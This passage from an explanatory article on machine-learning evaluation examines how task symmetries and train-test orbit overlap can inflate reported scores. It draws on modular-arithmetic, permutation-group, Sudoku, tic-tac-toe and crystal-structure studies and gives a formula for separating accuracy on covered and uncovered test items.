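In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza differ in practice. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and grouped the neurons that receive the attention layer's output by frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each group's inputs, and the points formed the disc that results from adding positions on a circle. The neurons of the supposed Clock also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which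 Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the Pizza. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, had a four-dimensional pattern.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that appears in every set. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for several architectures.

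This evidence weakens the claim that the standard transformer runs a pure Clock, but the large gap in distance irrelevance still needs an explanation. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues describe a general strategy that two networks can share while differing in their detailed calculations.

The choice of mathematical tool can also affect which algorithm a network appears to run. Earlier researchers thought that networks used a more complicated method for multiplication modulo p than for addition, because the networks' weights seemed to contain every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the weights gave this impression because the researchers had listed the numbers in the order suited to addition. Listing them as powers of a suitable number turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2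 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which equals 1. In this order, the network's embeddings contain only a few frequencies.

### Two explanations of the same permutation networks

Another dispute concerns networks that combine two permutations of five objects, the S₅ task. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks solve it with a generalized form of the Fourier method that uses matrices instead of angles. A *representation* assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. The network would score each answer c by

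trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose that ρ(a) is a table of 0s and 1s that records where each object goes. The trace then counts the objects that c sends to the same place as a and b combined, and only the correct answer scores 5. The proposal uses the smallest building blocks of such matrices, called irreducible representations.

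In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for one-number representations of whether a permutation is even or odd. Nearly every neuron responded to *cosets*, which are sets such as the 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 5. Such a neuron adds one number for each input, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset. There are 25 of these cosets, one for each pairing of object and place, and together they identify any permutation.

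Stander and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for the matrix method also fits their coset method. In the example with 0s and 1s, the trace equals the number of these cosets that c shares with the correct answer. A match between the trace formula and a network's outputs therefore can't show which method produced them.

They also intervened on 128 trained networks. A standard neuron outputs zero if its input is negative, so it misses half the cases in which the two numbers don't cancel. Replacing this rule with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100 per cent and reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset explanation predicts this improvement, but the researchers saw no reason to expect it from the matrix method. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it unchanged.

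Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of a representation rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. This explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs only five vectors, which form 25 pairs, while the other needs ten, which form 100.

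The score for c in such a circuit depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The circuit therefore has a learned equivariance, meaning that if an extra permutation comes before or after the original two, the scores rearrange to match the new correct answer.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy from each one. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly and calculated the correct answer's lead in score over every other answer. They then set an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this limit, the real network must be right. They report that the symmetry makes the lead the same for every input, so they only had to run the idealised network once.

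Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, and the average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4 per cent. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Running every input is a simpler way to measure accuracy, and it gave an average of 100 per cent. The guarantee tests whether an explanation contains enough detail to account for that accuracy. On inspection, many of the networks with poor guarantees did not follow Wu and colleagues' explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors were missing. All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues could not explain, had the neuron-level properties that the earlier papers described.

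Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention therefore supports an explanation strongly only if the alternatives predict a different result. A failed guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation either, because the assumptions used to derive the guarantee may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been true of their guarantee for the coset explanation.

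Later theoretical papers examine how these solutions arise. *Sequential Group Composition* analyses how irreducible representations emerge during training from very small starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the question for all finite groups.

### Does learning a symmetry cause generalization?

Hwang and Park argue that networks move from memorising to generalizing because they learn the symmetries of the task. For addition, they track two rules, commutativity and associativity:

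x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

They measure how far a network violates each rule by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers for the two sides. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the violation is

½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

where KL(p‖q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over all answers. The violation is zero if the probabilities match. If a network gives 14 a probability of 0.9 for 5 + 9 but 0.5 for 9 + 5, and the rest goes to one other answer, the violation is 0.44.

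Hwang and Park ran each task 20 times, and a soft threshold on this measure separated the runs that reached perfect test accuracy from those that did not. They show the threshold in plots for each task instead of giving one number. They found the same pattern in tasks on graph distances, where distances along a shortest path add up, and in comparisons, where A < B and B < C imply A < C.

For addition, the two rules differ greatly in strength. Commutativity alone still leaves 6,441 of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 to learn separately. A symmetric memoriser obeys it perfectly, and the simplest network of Pearce and colleagues had it built in but failed to generalize. Associativity is much more demanding. Suppose that a network can add 1 to any number and obeys associativity exactly. Then

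x + 2 = x + (1 + 1) = (x + 1) + 1

so it can also add 2, and by repeating the argument it can add any number. The 113 sums that involve adding 1 therefore determine the whole table. A network that fits its training data and almost never violates associativity has nearly learned addition already, so it isn't surprising that it also does well on the test. Associativity is also not a symmetry in the sense of a group of transformations of the input, because testing it requires feeding the network's own answer back in.

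High accuracy could also explain the correlation, since any network that answers every sum correctly must obey both rules. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* tested commutativity more strictly by leaving every sum that contained a particular number out of the training data. It trained five transformers on addition modulo 100 and checked whether they gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. On the excluded sums, agreement stayed above the chance level of 1 per cent but never recovered from an early drop. On ordinary test sums, it rose to nearly 100 per cent. The transformers' learned commutativity therefore extended only weakly to an unfamiliar number.

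Hwang and Park's intervention is better evidence than the correlation. They added a penalty for violating the rules, and networks reached perfect accuracy in fewer steps on arithmetic, graph and comparison tasks. In one experiment without weight decay, training was up to 100 times faster. But an associativity penalty can also link sums whose answers are missing from the training data, which gives the network information about the task that ordinary training doesn't. The intervention therefore shows that enforcing the rules speeds up generalization, but not that networks trained without the penalty generalize for the same reason.

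Hwang and Park also argue that weight decay is not essential, because a network trained without it reached perfect accuracy. Nanda and colleagues had found that their networks did not grok without some form of regularization such as weight decay. The two results are compatible, since Hwang and Park trained on 80 per cent of the table and Nanda and colleagues on 30 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also found that the delay before generalization disappeared with enough data.

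### Correct products from misread digits

A system can also give correct answers while misinterpreting its inputs, as in some neurosymbolic systems, where a neural network converts inputs into concepts and fixed rules turn the concepts into predictions. For example, a driving system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would still correctly predict that the car should stop. Such errors are called reasoning shortcuts. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, studied how many of them are relabellings that do not change the rules' predictions.

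Xu trained networks on arithmetic with pairs of handwritten digits, giving them the result of each calculation but not the identity of the digits. In 94 cases, the trained networks misread digits but still got the right result, and all 94 were products of zero. No such errors occurred for 48 other results that Xu analysed. When Xu changed the multiplication rule so that 7 behaved like 0, all the errors occurred in products of 7 instead.

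Arithmetic largely explains this pattern. If one digit is 0, misreading the other doesn't change the product, whereas a single misreading nearly always changes a non-zero product or a sum. Xu simulated random misreadings at each network's error rates, and these also concentrated at zero. But the simulation produced only 6.2 such errors per network, against 9.4 in the real networks, so random misreadings don't account for all of them.

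Relabelling explained 70.2 per cent of the 94 errors. Reading (0, 7) as (0, 3) counts as relabelling, because swapping 7 and 3 in the second position never changes whether a product is zero. Reading (0, 7) as (0, 0) does not count, because a one-to-one relabelling that turned 7 into 0 would also turn 0 into another digit and make some zero products non-zero.

In another experiment, with rules about the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of objects, relabelling explained all 20,223 errors that left the prediction correct. This result was mathematically certain, because in that task relabelling connects every pair of concept readings that satisfy the rules. The experiment therefore confirmed that the theory applied to the task but gave no evidence about which errors training makes more likely.

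In the digit experiment, a single network read both digits, so it couldn't learn a different relabelling for each position. Xu therefore repeated the experiment with a separate perception network for each digit. These systems made 101 errors that left the result correct, again all with a product of zero, and relabelling explained 71.3 per cent of them. Allowing each position its own relabelling made almost no difference. In both versions, the errors didn't show in the final answers, and Xu found them only by comparing the digits the networks read with the true ones.

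## How can a reader work out what share of a score comes from symmetry?

A reader with only a published score and a description of the data can estimate how much of the score could come from symmetry, though finding out which algorithm the network runs requires access to its weights. To make the estimate, the reader names the architecture's symmetries, checks that the correct answers respect them, computes the orbit coverage, and calculates accuracy separately for covered and uncovered test items.

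### Naming the symmetries and checking the labels

The list of symmetries has to cover the whole model, because position embeddings or padding can break a symmetry that a single layer has. It also has to include symmetries that come from training on transformed copies of the inputs or averaging predictions over such copies at test time, since either can make a model nearly or exactly symmetric.

If the architecture doesn't guarantee a symmetry, someone with access to the model can measure how well it holds. Nagar and Tan (2026) did this in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* with small language models they had trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. The models chose corresponding moves on rotated or reflected versions of a board only about 57 per cent of the time. Many positions have several equally good moves, so some of the mismatches may be harmless, but the models were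 clearly far from symmetric.

The next step is to check whether the correct answers carry over to the transformed items, because stored answers carry over only if they do. In chess they often don't, because pawns move in one direction and turning the board round usually changes who is winning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore tests language models on rotated chess positions only after removing the pawns. It also discards pairs of positions if Stockfish, a strong chess program, gives them clearly different evaluations.

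The orbits should account for everything the model receives. *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets* (Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev, 2019) searched 54 datasets for isomorphic graphs, which differ only in how their nodes are numbered. In MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, 42 per cent of the graphs had an isomorphic partner when atom types were ignored, and 7 per cent belonged to groups with conflicting labels. When atom types were included, 19 per cent had a partner and no labels conflicted. The second count is the right one for a network that receives atom types.

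### Computing orbit coverage

A reader can compute coverage by converting every item to a standard form shared by its whole orbit. For tic-tac-toe, Nagar and Tan write out a board in all eight orientations and keep the version that comes first in dictionary order. Two boards belong to the same orbit exactly when their standard forms match. The game's 5,478 positions fall into 765 orbits, so if a random 80 per cent of positions are in the training set, nearly every test position shares an orbit with a training position.

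Removing exact duplicates from a test set can still leave symmetric copies of training examples. In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) checked several Sudoku datasets for overlap. In the 6 by 6 set, none of the 180 test solutions appeared in training, but all 180 were relabelled or rearranged versions of training solutions. The 9 by 9 sets had no overlap of either kind.

The 6 by 6 figure compares solutions rather than puzzles, so it isn't strictly orbit coverage. Two puzzles can have equivalent solutions but different clues, and a symmetric memoriser that looks up whole puzzles would not match them. A network that had stored the solution grids could still use the clues to pick one. Komissarov writes that no 6 by 6 split can avoid this overlap, because only about fifty essentially different grids exist. That small number is a good reason to distrust a random split, but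 holding out whole classes of equivalent grids would avoid the overlap.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *What must be built in?*, took this approach with 4 by 4 Sudoku, which has 288 solution grids. They first held out 58 grids at random and found that every one was a relabelling of a training grid. The 288 grids fall into two types under the full set of symmetries, so for a stricter test they trained on one type and tested on the other. The drawback of this split is that no puzzle of the test type needs more than three rounds of deduction, while the training type includes puzzles that need five.

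Coverage also depends on each model's training data, so it can differ between models on the same leaderboard. WBM is a set of crystals for testing stability predictions. *CrystalJev* (2026) found that 99.4 per cent of the distinct structures in WBM have a counterpart in Alexandria, a database on which some models train. Other models train on versions of Alexandria without these structures, or on different data. The same WBM score is therefore much better evidence of generalization for some models than for others.

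### Splitting the score

If C is the coverage, the overall accuracy is

accuracy = C × (accuracy on covered items) + (1 − C) × (accuracy on uncovered items)

Ivanov and colleagues give this formula for graphs. For a board game with eight symmetries and a training set of 30 per cent of all positions, coverage is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 91.8 per cent. Suppose a network scores 95 per cent on held-out positions and gets every covered one right. Out of 1,000 test positions, 918 are covered, so the network gets 32 of the 82 uncovered positions right, an accuracy of about 39 per cent.

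Symmetry and stored answers could explain at most 918 of the 950 correct answers, or 97 per cent. The true number may be lower, because a network that had learned the game's rules would also get the covered positions right. Whether the other 32 correct answers are evidence of learning depends on how often guessing would succeed. Guessing would get about 8 of the uncovered positions right if each had ten equally likely answers, but 41 if each had two, in which case the 32 would not be evidence of learning.

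The 39 per cent is the lowest accuracy on uncovered positions consistent with the overall score. If the network got 99 per cent of the covered positions right, its accuracy on the uncovered ones would be about 50 per cent. For an exactly symmetric network, training accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy on covered items. For other networks, the only reliable method is to score covered and uncovered items separately. Even then, a sample of 82 positions leaves a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

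Uncovered items may also be harder. *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants* (2026) notes that removing test crystal structures similar to training ones should raise the error somewhat, even without leakage. Gao and Huang reduced this problem by comparing two sets of new puzzles, one with held-out solution grids and one with solution grids from training. At each difficulty level, the average number of empty cells differed by at most 0.3 between the sets.

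Scoring symmetric relations separately can also change which model looks best. On the knowledge graph FB15k-237, *KGxBoard* (Widjaja, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2022) ranked RESCAL fourth overall but first on symmetric relations.

### Further tests

A low score on uncovered items is a warning that symmetry may account for much of the overall held-out score. Even when the model scores well on those items, the score doesn't show which algorithm it learned. The tests in the table can help narrow down the explanation.

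| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit-disjoint split | Whether the model beats guessing when no test item has a relative in training | Other shortcuts, and whether the new test items are harder |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup up to symmetry | The score from copying the answer of the most similar training item, after trying every transformation | Whether the network does anything similar |
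| Untrained or partly trained model | What the architecture contributes before training, or while the model is still memorising | Whether the fully trained model still relies on it |
| Symmetry added or removed at test time | How much a trained model's answers depend on the symmetry | How well a model trained differently would do |
| Wrong-group control | Whether the benefit depends on the symmetry matching the task | Which algorithm the model uses |
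| Matched task without the symmetry | Whether accuracy falls when stored answers no longer carry over | Whether the new task is harder for other reasons |
| Larger or longer inputs | Whether the model's method works beyond the training sizes | Why a model fails, if it does |
| Internal interventions | Which internal values the answer depends on | Whether a different algorithm would respond in the same way |

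Ivanov and colleagues replaced a model's answer with the stored label whenever a test graph was isomorphic to a training graph and the labels in its group of isomorphic graphs agreed. On MUTAG, this lookup raised a graph network's accuracy from 82.9 to 86.7 per cent, and that of the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, which compares graphs by their local patterns, from 86.2 to 90.7 per cent. They conclude that repeated graphs can inflate accuracy by as much as 5 per cent. But they measured how much lookup adds to a model's score, not how much of the original score came from repeated graphs.

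Komissarov's Sudoku solver shows the effect of adding a symmetry at test time. The solver starts by ruling out digits for each cell. On 180 hard 6 by 6 puzzles, this first step ruled out a digit that the solution needed in 43 cases, and the solver failed exactly those puzzles. Komissarov then ran the network on eight copies of each puzzle with the digits randomly relabelled, and ruled out a digit only if it was ruled out in all eight. The solver then got all 180 puzzles right without further training. Running the network eight times on the unchanged puzzle fixed none of the 43 errors, so the gain came from the relabelling and not from the extra computation. The network had therefore not fully learned the digit symmetry. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the original 76 per cent score came from symmetry.

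Tests on larger inputs need a baseline. Komissarov trained a network on 4 by 4 and 6 by 6 puzzles and then gave it 9 by 9 positions. When the network ruled out a digit, it was right 97.7 per cent of the time. But basic Sudoku rules, applied to the cells already decided, accounted for 98.3 per cent of the digits that could correctly be ruled out. Among the remaining candidates, the network was right only 33 per cent of the time when it ruled one out. It had mostly learned to apply the basic rules on a larger board, which is real generalization but much less than a reader would infer from the 97.7 per cent.

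A model can also fail more often on larger inputs even when it is tested on its training data. A crystal is a repeating pattern of atoms, and many different blocks of atoms, called unit cells, can describe the same crystal. Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues (2025), in *All that structure matches does not glitter*, trained a generator on 353 descriptions of a single carbon crystal and tested it on the same data. It reproduced the crystal in 60 per cent of cases with six atoms per cell, but in 39 per cent with eight. The generator's architecture didn't treat different cells of the same crystal as equivalent, and training on every test example didn't make up for that.

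Intervening on a model's internal activity can show where it makes a decision without showing how. Nagar and Tan ran a model on one tic-tac-toe board and replaced its activity at a late layer with its activity on another board that had a different best move. The model switched to the second board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs of boards, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the activity came from an unrelated board. The late layer therefore carries information that determines the move, but many ways of choosing a move could produce this result. The Clock and Pizza networks were hard to tell apart for a similar reason.

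### Shortcuts that survive an orbit-disjoint split

An orbit-disjoint split removes only the relationships its designer listed. In LIT-PCBA, a benchmark for finding drug candidates, *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation sets, along with more than 350 pairs of active molecules that were very similar but not identical. Matching molecules while ignoring how their atoms are numbered would find the repeated inactive molecules but not the similar active pairs.

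Removing transformed copies from the test set doesn't rule out shortcuts learned from other patterns in the training data. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) trained models to classify finished tic-tac-toe boards, using ten boards and all their rotations and reflections, 76 boards in total. The test set excluded the 66 transformed copies. But ten boards can't include every winning arrangement, so a model might learn that an X in the centre usually goes with one label. Rotating a board doesn't change its centre, so this shortcut would work equally well on new orbits. To test for such shortcuts, the paper built a second test set of 224 boards on which the numbers of Xs, Os and blanks in the centre, corners and edges pointed to the wrong label.

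An orbit-disjoint split can also cause a failure unrelated to memorising, as it did for the recursive feature machines in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*. A low score on one such split is therefore weak evidence that a model can only memorise.

### What else changes when a symmetry is removed

Retraining a model without its symmetry changes other things too, so it doesn't isolate what the symmetry contributes. In the addition model g(h(a) + h(b)), both inputs share one table of symbols. Giving each input its own table doubles the number of values to learn. It also halves the training data for each value, because the first table learns about the number 5 only from sums in which 5 comes first. The new model might do worse because it can't reuse answers from mirror pairs, because it can fit the training data in more ways, or because it learns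 more slowly. Adly designed the wrong-group and regularised networks to separate some of these explanations.

Komissarov's results show how much training time can matter. A network that learned separate information for each cell's position solved none of the standard 6 by 6 puzzles after 5,000 training steps. Adding weights that depended only on whether two cells shared a row, column or box raised this to 99 per cent. The first network could also learn to solve some puzzles with more training, which the 5,000-step result doesn't show. It solved 16 per cent after 15,000 steps and an average of 37 per cent after 50,000. Komissarov concludes that the added weights mainly helped the network learn faster, rather than giving it a new ability.

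Changing the split has a similar problem, since keeping related items together often leaves less data for training. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) deals with this in a study of solar cells, where devices from the same publication tend to be alike. It keeps the test devices fixed and compares training sets with and without other devices from the same publications, adding unrelated devices to keep the training sets the same size. The same design would work for symmetry, with orbits in place of publications.

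### How far scores moved in published re-splits

Several groups have changed a split or cleaned a test set and reported scores for both versions. Nagar and Tan compared a random split with one that held out whole orbits. Martirossyan and colleagues regrouped crystals to keep all those with the same chemical formula together, and measured how many test structures the generators could reproduce. *Matbench Discovery* (2023), the benchmark that uses WBM, reports scores on its full test set and on a version without repeated structures or structures that overlap with a common training database. The score is how many times more often a model finds a stable material than random selection would.

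| Data | Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Whole orbits held out | 74% | 71% |
| MP-20 crystals | DiffCSP | Same formula kept together | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| MP-20 crystals | FlowMM | Same formula kept together | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| MP-20 crystals | OMatG | Same formula kept together, model retuned | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| perov-5 crystals | DiffCSP | Same formula kept together | 57.7% | 78.9% |
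| WBM crystals | MACE | Repeats removed from test | 3.5 | 3.85 |

On tic-tac-toe, a symmetric memoriser's score would have fallen from nearly 100 per cent to the level of guessing. Nagar and Tan take the small drop in their models' scores as a sign that the models made little use of symmetry. The drop alone can't establish this, because the score of a model that had mastered the game wouldn't have fallen either. The 57 per cent agreement on transformed boards is stronger evidence.

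The scores on perov-5 rose because the overlap between its training and test sets had made the test harder. Most formulas in this dataset have two quite different crystal structures, and the random split often put one in training and the other in the test, so a generator that reproduced the structure it had seen was wrong. The new split also puts both structures of a formula in the same test set, which gives the generator two attempts at each. On WBM, MACE's score rose largely because the share of stable materials in the test set fell from 16.7 to 15.3 per cent, which made random selection less successful.

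Removing repeats often barely changes the score. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) recalculated the WBM structures and found that removing repeats changed its main score, F1, by less than 0.001, but only 1.9 per cent of the structures were repeats. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), models tracked the state of a chess game from its list of moves. About 22.5 per cent of the states in human test games had appeared in training, yet accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the rest. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out every shortcut.

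For photographs, researchers usually look for near-duplicates rather than exact orbits. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent of those in CIFAR-100 have near-duplicates in the training set. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed near-duplicates from the test sets of its image classifiers and found almost no effect on accuracy.

The formula for splitting a score explains why small overlaps matter so little. The overall accuracy exceeds the accuracy on uncovered items by

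C × (accuracy on covered items − accuracy on uncovered items)

About 3.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images have near-duplicates in the training set. If a classifier gets all of these right and 90 per cent of the other test images, the overlap raises its score by 0.033 × 10, or about 0.3 percentage points. The effect can be large only if many test items have a counterpart in the training set and the model can exploit the match. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's addition networks met both conditions early in training. They got about a third of held-out sums right when mirror pairs were split between the training and test sets, and almost none when each pair was kept together.

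### Is a score inflated if real use resembles the test?

A model's users may not care why it is right. If they plan to use the board-game network on positions from the same source as the test, 95 per cent correctly forecasts its accuracy, and quoting only the 39 per cent would mislead them. *Neural networks trained on synthetically generated crystals can extract structural information* (2023) uses a strict split, with each type of crystal structure wholly in training or wholly in test, but concedes that such a split isn't always the most sensible choice. A laboratory that mostly makes variants of known materials, for example, might learn more from a random split.

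This defence holds only if coverage stays the same. If half of the positions in real use were covered instead of 92 per cent, the network's accuracy would fall to about 70 per cent, and with no coverage it would fall to 39 per cent. Readers can calculate the accuracy for their own use if a paper reports accuracy on covered and uncovered positions separately, but not from the overall score alone. If a network is only approximately symmetric, the mix of orientations must also stay the same. Lawrence and colleagues found that common datasets strongly favour some orientations.

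Claims about reasoning, new sizes or new domains need evidence from outside the covered items. *Matbench Discovery* gives its main results on the cleaned test set because they better reflect how well a model extrapolates to unfamiliar materials. Even perfect accuracy on uncovered positions wouldn't show that a network could play on a larger board. Nagar and Tan describe their two tic-tac-toe splits as "separate designs answering different questions". Much of the dispute over inflation disappears once researchers say what a score is meant to measure.

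Symmetry can also improve accuracy on test items that aren't equivalent to any training item, as it did for Pellizzoni and Weber's Sudoku solver. Komissarov's solver got less than 1 per cent of 9 by 9 puzzles right without augmentation and 96.5 per cent after training on copies with relabelled digits, although no test solution was equivalent to a training solution. Symmetry produced nearly all of that improvement without the solver repeating stored solutions, so the 96.5 per cent is good evidence that it can solve new 9 by 9 puzzles.
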